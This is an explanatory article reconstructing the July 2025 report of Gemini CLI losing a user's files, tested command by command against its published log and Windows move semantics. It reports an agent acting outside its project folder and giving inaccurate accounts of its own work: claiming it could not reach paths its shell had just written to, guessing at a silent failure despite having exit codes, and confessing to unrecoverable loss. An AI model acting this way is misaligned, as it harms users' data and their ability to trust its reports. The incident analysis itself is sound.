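# Reconstructing the July 2025 Gemini CLI file-loss report from its published command log

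## The July 2025 report and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini CLI is a Google program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer. It runs in the command line, a text window where people type instructions instead of clicking. In July 2025 a user named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI had destroyed his files while reorganising one folder. He published the text of the session with his report. News sites and incident databases then cited the case as an example of an AI agent deleting a person's work.

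The report circulated with the explanation that Gemini CLI had failed to create a folder, had not detected the failure, and had then moved the files one after another to the same name, so that each replaced the one before it. Readers who knew the Windows commands disputed this on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. One of them, suttontom, quoted Gupta as later saying, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." The root is the top level of the drive. The quotation is second-hand, though suttontom linked to Gupta's own bug report. If it is accurate, no files were deleted, so the event is best called the reported loss.

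### The report, its dates and its documents

Mashable, in *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), identified Gupta as a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware. Gupta described himself as a "curious PM" (product manager) trying out vibe coding, not a developer. Slashdot, in *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, repeated Ars Technica's definition of vibe coding as producing and running code through ordinary language, without close attention to how the code works. Mashable contacted Gupta through an X profile that matched his GitHub account, and the person who replied confirmed having written the post. This gives some outside support for Gupta's authorship of the report, but Mashable's evidence for the loss itself was his word and the session he had published. Google did not respond before the article appeared.

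Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product. He worked on a Windows machine, in a test folder he had named claude-code-experiments. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was running in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". The request, as a commenter copied it into the Hacker News thread, does not specify whether the project folder should go inside the test folder or next to it. WinBuzzer, in *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), described it as a new subdirectory, while Mashable reported that Gupta looked for it on his desktop. The location matters because the whole dispute is about where some files went.

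He did not find the folder. After several failed searches, Gemini CLI printed a long apology that included "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and "I have lost your data". According to the apology, the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location", and security restrictions prevented any search outside the project folder. Read literally, most of this describes files that the program could not find, which is a weaker claim than that they were destroyed, although the apology ended by calling the failure irreversible. Mashable described the code as purely experimental, so little was at stake.

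The sources differ slightly on dates. *Incident 1178*, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI systems, dates the incident 21 July 2025. WinBuzzer dates Gupta's post-mortem 25 July, but the account was public by 24 July, when Slashdot relayed an Ars Technica article about the destroyed files. Perhaps Gupta filed the bug report first and posted the longer analysis later, or perhaps WinBuzzer has the day wrong. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), is also dated 25 July, and Slashdot ran a second story, *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, from Mashable on 26 July. The safest reading is that the session took place on or about 21 July and the account was first published by 24 July.

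The correction is harder to date. The frontpage copy of the thread gives only rough ages for comments, and it lists suttontom's as six months old, like all the others. That would put it within weeks of the original report. Gupta told Mashable by email that the episode had made him lose trust in Gemini CLI, and the email reads as if he had not yet found anything.

He published three things, and they do not have equal weight as evidence:

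- A blog post, which he submitted to Hacker News himself under the title "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". (To hallucinate, of a language model, is to produce false statements in the form of fact.) It contains the first explanation. According to passages that commenters quoted, Gupta warned there that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and that he had analysed the session with the help of AI. He asked experts to tell him whether the result was accurate.
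- Issue 4586 in the Gemini CLI project on GitHub, the site where Google hosts the program's code. An issue is a numbered bug report that anyone can read and answer.
- A text file attached to that issue, holding the terminal session. This is the published log. The AI Incident Database links to it and calls it a "purported record" of the "full powershell conversation".

"Purported" is a fair word for the log, because Gupta supplied it and outsiders have no independent copy to compare it with. It is still the closest thing to primary evidence in the case. The blog post is an interpretation of the session by someone who said he was unsure of it, so the log should take precedence where the two conflict.

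### One file move, by hand and by agent

The dispute turns on a few ordinary facts about how computers move files. Suppose that Ana has a folder called old on her desktop, with two files in it, and wants both files in a new folder beside it. She opens a terminal in old and types:

```
mkdir ..\new
move a.txt ..\new
move b.txt ..\new
```

The *shell* is the program that interprets these lines. On Windows it is usually cmd.exe or PowerShell, and the two handle moves differently. The first line creates a folder, or directory (mkdir is short for "make directory"). The other two lines put the files into it.

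Those lines don't give the full location of `new`. The shell works it out from its *working directory*, the folder from which a command runs, which here is `C:\Users\Ana\Desktop\old`. Two dots mean "one level up", so `..\new` leads to `C:\Users\Ana\Desktop\new`. A path like this, whose meaning depends on the working directory, is called a *relative path*. If Ana had typed the same `mkdir` line in a shell whose working directory was `C:\Temp`, it would have created `C:\new`. Windows would have reported no error, because the command would have succeeded, but Ana would have seen no `new` folder on her desktop.

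She could also have replaced the two moves with one, `move * ..\new`. The asterisk is a *wildcard*, a symbol that stands for any name, so one command can cover many files. Shells and commands differ in what a wildcard matches, for instance whether it includes folders as well as files.

Every command returns a number when it ends, called its *exit status*. Zero normally means success, and any other number means an error. As gwynforthewyn remarked in the Hacker News thread, programs seldom distinguish between error numbers and just check for zero. Success here means only that the command carried out the instruction it received. In the `C:\Temp` case, mkdir would return zero because it did create a folder at the address it was given.

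The effect of the move command depends on whether the destination exists. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it under its old name. If nothing exists there, the command uses the last part of the path as the file's new name. So if Ana skips the first line and types `move a.txt ..\new`, she gets no folder, and a.txt ends up on her desktop as a file called new. Commenters in the thread pointed out that the equivalent Linux command does the same with a single file, and one of them, crazygringo, called the design atrocious by today's standards. The first explanation of Gupta's case depends on what happens when a second file is moved to the same destination.

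Ana doesn't type these commands herself when she uses a *coding agent*, a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer. She writes in English that she wants her files in a new folder. A program called the *harness* sends her message to the model with a description of the available tools. The model answers with a *tool call*, a request to the harness to do one thing, such as running `mkdir ..\new` or listing the contents of a folder. The harness does it, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with ordinary text instead of a tool call.

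The model therefore never accesses the disk directly. It knows about Ana's folders only through the text that the harness returns, and if the harness drops an error message, the model cannot recover it. A commenter called gpm, speaking of coding tools in general, reported cases where the tool did not register that a terminal command had failed, and others where it cut the output so short that it was useless.

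Two more properties of harnesses are relevant to Gupta's session. First, a harness can start its own shell, so the agent's commands may run in a different shell from the one the user types in (PowerShell in this case, going by the description of the log). Second, a harness's tools may have access to different folders. If a shell command can write outside the project folder but the folder-listing tool can't read there, the agent can put files somewhere and then be unable to see them.

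### Gemini CLI, then and now

Google uses the name Gemini for both its language models and the products it builds on them, and much of the commentary on the case doesn't distinguish between them. Gemini CLI is the harness, and the model it used in July 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Mashable. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. A commenter named melodyogonna described watching Gemini CLI repeatedly fail at a trivial code-style fix, then switching to another harness, Aider, which made the fix immediately with the same model. That is one person's anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat Gupta's session as evidence about the model alone.

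At the time, WinBuzzer described Gemini CLI as a recently launched competitor to the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was already open source, so anyone can read the code that passes commands to the shell. Gupta, a product manager, was using it to tidy a folder. This was not an unusual use, since Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Gemini CLI* is for users of all levels, including beginners, and has a group of exercises for tasks other than software development.

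The program has since gone through many versions. An undated package listing, openports.pl's *The sysutils/gemini-cli port*, gives the version as 0.57.0 and describes the program as an open-source agent that can read and edit files, run shell commands and search the web. The listing also mentions a sandbox option, which runs the agent in a closed-off environment to contain its mistakes. That option existed in 2025 too, and at least one Hacker News reader asked why Gupta had not switched it on. Zhang, Dai and colleagues chose Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for a study of engineering defects in widely used AI coding tools, partly because all three have public issue trackers with many user reports. Gupta's report is issue 4586 in the Gemini CLI tracker.

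### Two questions about the log

The first question is what the published log shows happened on Gupta's computer. In the *overwriting explanation*, the one in the blog post, the destination folder was never created and each moved file replaced the one before it, until only one was left. In the *wrong-location explanation*, the folder was created, but not where Gupta and Gemini CLI looked for it. Both explanations fit what Gupta saw at the end, an emptied test folder and no project folder on the desktop, but they differ in what else should be on the disk. If the files overwrote one another, one should remain at the destination under the folder's name, whereas all of them should still exist if they went to the wrong place. The overwriting explanation also requires that the Windows move command replace one file with the next without stopping or giving a warning.

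A stranger can test that last requirement. Gupta's readers had no access to his computer or to the model as it ran that day, but they had a list of short commands for a widely used operating system. They could therefore do a *replay*, which means running recorded commands again, without the model, to see what they do. *Re-elicitation* means giving a model the same task again to see whether it chooses the same actions. Its results can differ on every attempt, and even a perfect repetition would only be evidence of the model's habits. The move command, given the same shell and the same folders, does the same thing each time. But a replay needs those starting conditions as well as the commands, and a record of a terminal session may not contain them. It preserves what appeared on the screen, which may leave out a command's exit status, the shell that ran it and the working directory it ran from.

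## What the published log records, command by command

The sequence below comes secondhand from people who read the published log or Gupta's blog post at the time and quoted or described parts of them, mostly in the Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces. The AI Incident Database lists the log under the file name gemini.cli.screw.up.txt. These readers seldom said which source they were quoting, and they quoted what interested them, so some steps are quoted word for word and others are only mentioned.

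### What the screen, the model and the disk each recorded

The harness ran Gupta's commands through a tool named `run_shell_command`. Gupta was typing in PowerShell, but on Windows the tool used `cmd.exe /c`, according to Gemini CLI's documentation page *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, which was online by early July 2025. The `/c` makes cmd.exe run one command and then close, so each tool call got a new shell. A change of folder in one call did not carry over to the next.

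A complete 2025 copy of the Gemini CLI page lists eight items that the tool returned to the model: the command, the directory, the standard output, the standard error, any error the process reported, the exit code (another name for the exit status), any signal that ended the command, and the identifiers of background processes. Programs print ordinary results to standard output and error messages to standard error. The page recommends checking the standard error, error and exit code fields to see whether a command succeeded.

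A copy of the tool's source code on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and code, shows how the harness put this message together. The copy is undated, and nothing ties it to the version Gupta ran, but its fields match the documentation apart from one addition, a process group number. For a mkdir that worked, this code would have sent the model the following (the process number is invented):

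```
Command: mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
Directory: (root)
Stdout: (empty)
Stderr: (empty)
Error: (none)
Exit Code: 0
Signal: (none)
Background PIDs: (none)
Process Group PGID: 4312
```

Gupta would not have seen any of these lines. Unless the user had turned on debug mode, the code displayed only what the command itself printed or, for some failures, a short substitute message.

| Result of the command | What the model received | What appeared on the screen |
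|---|---|---|
| It succeeded and printed nothing | Exit code 0, both output fields marked empty | Nothing below the command |
| It failed and printed an error | The error text and a non-zero exit code | The error text |
| It failed and printed nothing | A non-zero exit code, both output fields marked empty | "Command exited with code", and the number |

The screen was the less complete record, but it did show failures. If Gupta's version worked like this copy, a blank space under a command meant an exit status of zero, because any other status would have produced a visible line. The code stops collecting output as soon as the command exits, so it could miss a late error message. Even then, the model would receive the exit status and the screen would show the substitute message. mkdir could have "failed silently", as the agent later suggested, only if it failed and returned zero.

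The code fills the Directory field with the directory the model requested, or with "(root)" if it requested none, although the documentation describes the field as the place where the command ran. Here "(root)" means the top folder of the project, not the C:\ root where Gupta reportedly found his files. The Command field repeats the text the model wrote, which may differ from the text Windows received. The model therefore had better information than Gupta about whether a command succeeded, but not about where it ran.

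The published log appears to be a copy of the screen, because the AI Incident Database describes it as a PowerShell conversation and the commenter daxfohl called a step "Shell move". "Shell" is the name the code displays for the tool. A reader of the log therefore has the right-hand column of the table and has to infer the middle one. The reader must also infer what happened on the disk from both columns, except where the agent listed a folder's contents.

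### The request and the refused rename

In the wording copied by a commenter named pmxi, Gupta's request began "ok great, first of all let's rename the folder you are in". This opening suggests that the session, and perhaps the log, began with an earlier exchange. He then asked the agent to move "all the existing files within this folder". The agent evidently took "files" to include subfolders, since it later moved those too.

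pmxi objected to the request itself. A coding agent is supposed to work inside the folder where the user starts it, and this instruction reached outside. Renaming a folder changes an entry in the folder above it, so even the first half of the request concerned a place that the agent was not meant to touch.

The agent's next surviving words are "It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in" and "Let's try a different approach", both from a comment by nojs. No source includes a rename command or an error message. The agent may have tried the rename and received an error, or concluded without trying that it was impossible. The words "I see" come just before the first quotation and read like a response to an error.

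Its conclusion was correct in either case, because Windows blocks renaming a folder while a running program is using it as a working directory. Gemini CLI itself was running in the test folder, so Windows would have blocked the rename even if the harness had been starting its shells somewhere else. The failed rename is therefore weak evidence about the shell's working directory.

WinBuzzer describes the new plan as creating the directory and then moving the files into it. The name "AI CLI experiments" does not appear again in any of the sources. The agent seems to have dropped the rename and gone on to the second half of the request.

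### The mkdir command

The next command was `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Two commenters give it, Ukv with the quotation marks and gwynforthewyn without them. Because the folder's name contains a space, cmd.exe would read the unquoted version as two names and create two folders, anuraag_xyz in the parent folder and project in the working directory. Ukv's version is more likely to be right, since every full copy of the move command that followed has quotation marks around the same path.

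An example that several readers copied from the blog post misnames the folder as anuraag_xyz_project, with an underscore where the real name has a space. A name without a space needs no quotation marks, so the example differs slightly from the command Gupta was trying to explain.

The agent's command used `..\`, which would place the project folder next to the test folder rather than inside it. If the command is accurate, WinBuzzer's description of a new subdirectory is wrong. If the test folder was on the desktop, as Gupta's later search there implies, the new folder should have appeared on the desktop too.

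Ukv reported that no error appeared under the command and guessed from this that mkdir had succeeded, though perhaps not in the expected place. The code described above gives good reason to think mkdir did succeed. The case would be stronger if someone had recorded that the space under the command was completely blank. A successful mkdir prints nothing in cmd.exe but prints a short table describing the new folder in PowerShell, so a blank space would have shown both that the command succeeded and that the shell was cmd.exe.

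gwynforthewyn suggested a different reading, in which mkdir failed because the folder above lay outside Gemini CLI's sandbox. The copied code contains no such check. It validates the directory that the model asks for, uses the first word of the command to ask the user for permission, and passes the command to cmd.exe without examining the paths in it. A separate sandbox could still have blocked the command, but a refusal there should have produced an error.

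It is also unclear how many times the agent ran mkdir. A commenter called llm_nerd, criticising Gupta's analysis, said Gupta was complaining that the agent might have made the directory more than once. A second attempt would help show whether the folder existed, because cmd.exe reports an error when a folder already exists at the given path. No witness quotes a second mkdir or such an error.

### The first move and the listing that followed

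The best-attested command in the session is `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which clippyplz, layer8 and Ukv all quote identically. No source quotes its output, which may be the most useful line in the log. When fireattack tried a move to a nonexistent folder, using a path with a backslash at the end, cmd.exe printed an error that it could not find the path, followed by "0 file(s) moved". The output of Gupta's command would have included either the number of files moved or an error with the reason none were. It would also help establish whether the moves could have overwritten anything.

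The agent then looked at what was left in the test folder. daxfohl reported that this step showed only folders, and called it a "read", which suggests that the agent used the harness's folder-listing tool rather than a shell command. According to clippyplz, the agent treated the remaining folders as unexpected. The agent had used the asterisk to mean everything, but in cmd.exe a move with an asterisk takes only the top-level files and leaves the folders.

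This listing is the closest thing in the witnesses' accounts to a direct observation of the disk. It shows that the files were no longer in the test folder, so the move cannot simply have failed, because a failed move would have left them there. The folders remained, whereas PowerShell's version of the command would have moved them too. This points to cmd.exe, the shell the documentation specified.

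That match is also weak evidence that the log is authentic. Gupta admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows tool, and according to clippyplz, his analysis made the same mistake as the agent about what the asterisk covers. He is unlikely to have invented a detail that contradicted his explanation and matched how cmd.exe behaves.

The listing does not show where the files went. No witness mentions a listing from before the move, so the number of files and their names are unknown, and there is no inventory against which to check the later report that "these files" turned up in C:\.

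### The separate moves of the subfolders

The agent found the folders still there and moved them separately. Only clippyplz reports this step directly, although daxfohl's reference to a "first move attempt" implies that there were later attempts. Nobody quotes the commands, their output or the names of the folders.

The evidence that these moves did anything is the agent's description of the project directory as "now empty" in its closing admission. If that is accurate, the subfolders left the test folder just as the files had. clippyplz noticed that this is a problem for the blog post's explanation, because if the commands really ran, there should have been something at the destination afterward.

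Gupta presumably approved at least one of these commands. In the copied code, the harness asks the user to confirm a shell command before running it, and the user can also approve all later commands that start with the same word. One such approval for `move` would have covered every move in the rest of the session. No source describes the confirmation prompts, so it is unclear whether Gupta checked each command or let them run without checking.

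### The searches for the new folder

The Mashable excerpt on Slashdot mentions several failed searches, but none of the search commands survives.

llm_nerd's reading of the conversation was that the agent had moved the contents to a folder in the parent directory and then searched for that folder in the current one. A search like that would have failed even if every earlier command had worked perfectly. The agent repeatedly gave a reason for staying there, which clippyplz quoted: "I can only see and interact with files and folders inside the project directory". This may well have been true of its listing tool. It was not true of the shell tool, to which it had just given two commands with a destination outside the project.

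clippyplz noticed the inconsistency, and remarked that the agent seemed willing to work around its tools. The same comment reports that the command output showed no file or folder with the project's name on the desktop. At least one command therefore seems to have listed the desktop, or what the agent took to be the desktop. This matters more than the searches inside the test folder. Both the overwriting explanation and a mkdir that worked as intended should have left something with that name there, and Gupta's own look at the desktop found no folder either. The exact command would show how the agent addressed the desktop, and in particular whether a plain `..` reached it when the quoted path apparently had not.

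### The attempt to move everything back

The attempt to reverse the moves is the most poorly documented step. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta asked the agent to revert its actions and that its attempts to recover the files failed. The AI Incident Database also mentions failed attempts to revert, but the only news report it lists for the incident is WinBuzzer's, so it may not be independent confirmation. Nobody quotes the request, a command or an error message.

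WinBuzzer attributes the failure to the agent trying to recover files from a directory that had never existed, which assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The failure is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the wrong-location explanation. If the files had gone to an unexpected place because the shell was running from an unexpected folder, a command using the same relative path should have led back to the same place. The agent might have written the path differently the second time, or searched for the folder first and given up before trying to move anything. No witness copied the few lines of text that would show which of these happened.

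### The closing admission

The agent's final message survives in full. woah copied it into the Hacker News thread, and a commenter called immutable copied the same text into *Another AI fail*, a discussion on the forum feddit.it. The message is therefore much better documented than most of the commands it describes.

The agent could have based its remark that the project directory was empty on a listing. Its remark that mkdir had "likely failed silently" was a guess. If the harness followed the tool's documented return format, the model already had the exit code and should not have needed to guess. The agent also wrote that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, but the listing after the first move had shown the files gone from the test folder, as they would be after a successful move.

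immutable objected to the phrase "an unknown location". An agent with a record of its commands should be able to name the place to which it moved the files, even if it cannot look there. The objection is half right. Each move named a destination, so the address was in the conversation all along. What the conversation did not contain, if the Directory field held only "(root)", was the full path of the folder from which Windows had to work that address out.

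### What the posted text leaves out

None of the sources includes an exit status. Under the code's display rules, a blank result implies a status of zero, but when a command prints something, the screen shows the printed text and omits the status. The move commands probably printed something.

The log may also lack the exact line that Windows received. The copied code passes the model's command to Node.js, which runs Gemini CLI and builds the line that starts cmd.exe. By default, Node.js puts quotation marks around an argument that contains spaces and adds a backslash before any quotation mark already inside it, and the copied code does not switch this off. The first move command had quotation marks around its path, and the mkdir command probably did too, so cmd.exe may have received different text from what appeared on the screen. An extra backslash can change the meaning of a Windows path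 because backslashes separate folders.

No source gives the version of Gemini CLI, and the tool has changed since. Later documentation on Gemini CLI's own site still specifies cmd.exe, but a description of a more recent version, hosted by Mintlify, says Windows commands run through PowerShell. The return format has also changed. The 2026 documentation for Gemini CLI lists fewer return fields and omits the separate error and signal entries. Someone who repeated Gupta's request on a current release could get the same two command lines but a different result, because PowerShell handles both mkdir and move differently from cmd.exe.

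The log also omits the actual working directory. The documented default is the project root, and the copied code adds a directory to the displayed command only when the model specifies one. A command displayed without a directory therefore shows that the model did not specify one, but not that the shell actually started in the project root.

No witness describes a listing of the whole disk before or after the session. The agent listed the test folder and perhaps the desktop. A listing of C:\ with folder creation times would have shown whether mkdir had created a folder there during the session. The closest substitute is Gupta's later search of the drive, as quoted by suttontom.

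## The overwriting explanation, tested against how Windows moves files

In his blog post, Gupta explained the reported loss as four steps, each of which set up the next. Commenters copied the main sentences into the thread that frontpage reproduces. In plainer words, the steps were:

- mkdir failed to create the project folder, and the agent took the failure for a success.
- Windows turned `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` into a separate move for each file in the test folder.
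- With no folder at the destination, each of those moves became a rename, and every file got the same new name, "anuraag_xyz project".
- Each renamed file replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

The overwriting explanation requires all four to be true. If mkdir worked, the files had a folder to go into. If the wildcard move stayed a single command, the files did not overwrite one another. Gupta was right that a series of single-file moves to a missing folder can destroy data on Windows, but a single wildcard command moved his files.

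### Whether mkdir could have failed unnoticed

Gupta wrote that the mkdir command "almost certainly failed". According to gwynforthewyn, Gupta thought the number of error codes mkdir can return might have confused the model. That is unlikely, because the model only needed to check whether the code was zero.

The log shows no error under mkdir. Ukv objected that, as far as Ukv could tell, mkdir does not fail silently, and nobody in the thread produced a case of it failing and returning zero. This is programmers' experience, not a guarantee from Microsoft, but Gupta's "almost certainly" suggests that he was inferring the failure too, since an error message would have made it certain.

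llm_nerd noticed a contradiction as well. If the agent had created the folder more than once, as the post apparently complained, the folder existed when the moves ran, and the overwriting could not have started. The post also recommended checking whether a folder exists before creating it, which llm_nerd thought added little because mkdir reports an error in that case anyway. A check afterwards would have been more useful, because a listing of the parent folder would have shown whether the new folder was there.

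### What cmd.exe does with an asterisk

On Linux, the shell replaces an asterisk with the names of the matching files and then runs the move command, mv, once with the whole list. On Windows, cmd.exe passes the asterisk unchanged to its move command, which finds the matching files itself. In both systems a single command handles all the files, so it can detect that there are several and refuse a destination that isn't a folder. Gupta's explanation works only if something first splits the line into separate commands.

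HocusLocus suggested this might happen with a badly written replacement for move, or with an AI assistant that expands the wildcard itself and issues one command per file. The copy of Gemini CLI's shell tool on Hugging Face passes the model's command to cmd.exe as text, without replacing move or expanding the wildcard.

Two commenters argued about this on Linux, and both were right, because the result depends on how many files mv is given. fireattack said mv would rename a file if the destination folder was missing. do_not_redeem created three empty files, a, b and c, tried to move them all to `../notexist`, and got the error "No such file or directory". fireattack replied that the test should use one file, and when whilenot-dev tried that, mv gave no error. But do_not_redeem pointed out that Gupta's command had a wildcard, and that with only one file to move there would have been no loss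 to explain.

The mistake is easy to make. Another commenter, ndsipa_pomu, recommended mv options to limit the damage when someone moves everything in a folder to a destination that doesn't exist. According to do_not_redeem's test, mv would have refused that move anyway unless the wildcard matched only one file.

Readers disagreed about what cmd.exe does. layer8 and Ukv wrote that it also stops and shows the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". llm_nerd wrote that it creates the missing folder and moves the files into it, and said this was easy to verify. None of the three posted test output.

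Microsoft's current page on the move command doesn't cover missing destinations, but the company's older documentation does cover moving several files. *More*, an archived part of Microsoft's MS-DOS command reference, includes an entry for move with the rule that the destination for more than one file must be a directory name. Giving a filename instead produces the exact message that layer8 and Ukv quoted. *MOVE*, a page of the original MS-DOS help text, has the same message.

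llm_nerd's version has some history behind it as well. Roberts (1993), in *Move and Deltree*, a magazine column about MS-DOS 6, told readers that the command noticed a missing destination folder and offered to create it. O'Reilly's *move*, an entry in a handbook for Windows XP, still describes a prompt to confirm the creation of a directory. By default, according to the handbook, the command skips its prompts when it runs from a batch file, which is a text file of commands that cmd.exe carries out in order. Under those rules a folder could have appeared without any question on the screen.

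The sources may not conflict for MS-DOS itself, where an unused name could have led to the offer to create a folder and the name of an existing file to the error. Current Windows more likely gives the error. Microsoft's page now mentions only a prompt for overwriting, so the offer seems to have been removed, and two commenters independently cited the error. However, the MS-DOS manual is a poor guide to Windows in 2025. It also says that move replaces existing files without asking and cannot move a folder to another part of the disk, neither of which is still true. The disagreement is not quite settled without a recorded run on a current version of Windows.

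Who is right doesn't matter for Gupta's explanation, because no file replaces another in either case. If cmd.exe stops with an error, no file moves. If it creates the folder, the files go into it under their own names.

The listing after the first move showed only folders, which rules out the error in Gupta's case. Either mkdir had already made a folder at the destination, or the move command made one. The exception would be a test folder containing only one file, because the asterisk would then match one name and the move might become a rename. Nobody recorded how many files there were, but a single file would have had nothing to overwrite.

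### One file and no folder

Gupta's claim about renaming is closer to the truth. He cited Microsoft's page for his claim that when the destination doesn't exist, move gives the source file the destination's name "in the current directory". magicalist, gerdesj and Scandiravian each checked the page and did not find this rule. The page explains how to rename a folder but has no rule for a file whose destination is missing, and neither does an older version from Microsoft.

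The behaviour does exist, and tldr's *move*, a short summary of the cmd.exe command, lists renaming as the result when the target is not an existing directory. int_19h found this odd because Windows already has `ren`, a command that only renames files. `ren` dates from the first version of DOS, while `move` arrived with DOS 6, and Microsoft chose to let `move` rename files too.

Gupta was wrong about where the renamed file would go. The path `..\anuraag_xyz project` leads to the parent folder, not the current one. crazygringo took Gupta's wording for a typo after checking in a terminal, and it had also confused magicalist. It probably wasn't a typo, because a second passage from the post, quoted by do_not_redeem, describes the files being moved to the new name "within the original directory". The mistake affects where to look for the surviving file.

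The last step, in which each file replaces the one before, depends on whether cmd.exe prompts before overwriting. When fireattack tried to move a file called 1 into a parent folder that already contained a file called 1, cmd.exe displayed "Overwrite D:\3\test\1? (Yes/No/All)". According to Microsoft, the move command prompts by default unless it runs from a batch script. Adding `/y` turns the prompt off, and a user can make that the default with the COPYCMD setting.

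layer8 suggested that the agent might have been running its commands through a batch file, which would have removed the question. Gemini CLI's documentation describes something in between: the harness started cmd.exe with `/c` and a single command, so there was neither a person typing nor a batch file. Microsoft's page doesn't cover that case. The prompt therefore can't rule out silent overwriting. No reader of the log reported seeing the question in it, but that would be true both if the question was off and if no file was about to be replaced.

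### Three files and a missing folder

Suppose the working directory contains three files, a, b and c, and the folder above it contains nothing called x. The table shows what happens when someone tries to move the files to x. In the last column, the destination ends with a separator (`..\x\` on Windows, `../x/` on Linux), which marks x as a folder.

| Commands | Without a separator at the end | With a separator at the end |
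|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe: `move * ..\x` | Probably an error, and all three files stay. If llm_nerd is right, cmd.exe creates x and moves them into it | Probably an error, and all three files stay |
| cmd.exe, typed: `move a ..\x`, then the same for b and c | a becomes a file called x. cmd.exe asks before replacing it with b, and again before replacing it with c | Three errors, and all three files stay |
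| cmd.exe, from a batch file: the same three moves | Only the contents of c survive, in a file called x | Three errors, and all three files stay |
| PowerShell: `Move-Item * ..\x` | a becomes a file called x, then an error. b and c stay | Microsoft gives no rule |
| Linux: `mv a b c ../x` | An error, and all three files stay | An error, and all three files stay |
| Linux: `mv a ../x`, then the same for b and c | Only the contents of c survive, in a file called x | Three errors, and all three files stay |

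The batch-file row is the one that matches Gupta's account. This is what the folder above would contain after each command:

```
move a ..\x     x, with the contents of a
move b ..\x     x, with the contents of b (a is gone)
move c ..\x     x, with the contents of c (a and b are gone)
```

Each of these commands moves a file to the path it was given, so each should return an exit status of zero, which means success. When whilenot-dev moved one file to a missing destination on Linux, the exit status was zero. An agent that checked the status after every move would count every move as a success, even though moving three files this way loses two of them and moving a hundred loses ninety-nine.

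Nobody in the thread posted a run of that whole sequence on Windows, so the row combines separate rules. The tldr summary describes the rename. Essential Books' *move*, part of a text on batch scripting, confirms that moving one file onto another overwrites the second if the user agrees or the command comes from a batch script. The errors in the last column for single files in cmd.exe follow from fireattack's test with a trailing backslash, in which no file moved.

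PowerShell needs a separate row because `move` there is an alias for Move-Item, a different command. Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes nearly the same accident in an example that moves several text files to a folder called TextFiles. If the folder doesn't exist, PowerShell renames the first file to TextFiles and then reports that the file already exists. It doesn't create the folder, even with `-Force`. The first file is left with a misleading name, but no files disappear.

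This would matter if the agent's commands had run in PowerShell, the shell Gupta was typing in. All but one of his files should then still have been in the test folder after the first move, but the listing showed none there.

### When files really do overwrite one another

JP Software, the maker of an alternative Windows shell called TCC, warns users about the accident that Gupta described. TCC's SELECT command lets a user pick files from a list and can pass them to the move command one at a time. The manual explains that if the destination is not a folder, perhaps because its name was misspelled, each file overwrites the previous one and only the last remains. If SELECT passes the same files as one list, the move command detects the mistake and stops.

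This is almost exactly Gupta's explanation, and it also shows why that explanation doesn't fit a wildcard move. His account would have been plausible if the agent had moved each file by name, in a separate tool call, after an mkdir that had actually failed. A coding agent can easily work that way. It might name files individually because it wants only some of them, or it might write a loop that runs the move command once per file. The command can't detect the problem in a loop any more than it can when a person types each move separately.

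Ending the destination with a backslash is a simple protection. JP Software recommends it because a mistyped folder name then causes an error instead of becoming a filename. HocusLocus had made a habit of it years before. The example on Microsoft's page, `move \data\*.xls \second_q\reports\`, also ends with a backslash, but the agent's command did not. fireattack doubted that the habit was much of a safeguard with agents, because nobody can be sure that a language model will type the extra character every time.

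Linux users have other options. mjmas mentioned `-t`, which makes mv treat the destination as a directory and never as a new name, and ndsipa_pomu mentioned `--no-clobber`, which stops mv from overwriting anything. crazygringo blamed the commands themselves, arguing that moving and renaming should be separate commands so that the meaning of a line would not depend on which folders exist, and that neither command should overwrite a file without explicit permission.

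### The file that should have been left behind

If Gupta's files had overwritten one another, the last of them would have survived under the name "anuraag_xyz project", with no extension such as .txt or .py. clippyplz noticed that the log's output showed no such file and called this "the smoking gun". Ukv made the same argument and expected the last file to still be on the desktop.

The path in the agent's command implies that the surviving file should have been next to the test folder, which seems to have been on the desktop. Gupta's own wording would place it inside the test folder, but the listing there showed only subfolders.

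The argument is good but not conclusive. Nobody copied the desktop output into the thread, so the argument depends on clippyplz's reading. Gupta and the agent were both looking for a folder, and a command that lists only folders would have missed a file. Gupta might also have overlooked an icon for a file without an extension, though it would have had exactly the name he was looking for.

It also assumes that `..\` led to the desktop. If the shell was working in a different directory, the surviving file would be somewhere else too. That would weaken the overwriting explanation, because the files could be missing from the desktop without any of them having been overwritten.

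The overwriting explanation fits the subfolders even less well. If the files had overwritten one another, a file would have been at the destination when the agent tried to move the subfolders, and Windows does not let a folder replace a file. Those moves should have failed and left the subfolders behind, yet the agent later described the test folder as empty.

Supposing that nothing was at the destination by then doesn't help either. According to Essential Books, a folder moved to a name that doesn't exist takes that name, and JP Software copies this behaviour in TCC for compatibility with cmd.exe. The first subfolder would therefore have become the "anuraag_xyz project" folder, and the next would have gone inside it. Gupta would have found a folder with the right name on his desktop, containing some of his work. Both versions assume that the agent sent the subfolders to the same path as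 the files, which is likely but unconfirmed because nobody quoted those commands.

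## The files found in C:\ and the explanations that fit

If Gupta's files did not overwrite one another, they should still have been somewhere on his computer. According to suttontom's comment in the thread that frontpage reproduces, Gupta eventually found them at the top level of his C: drive.

### Gupta's reply, as suttontom quoted it

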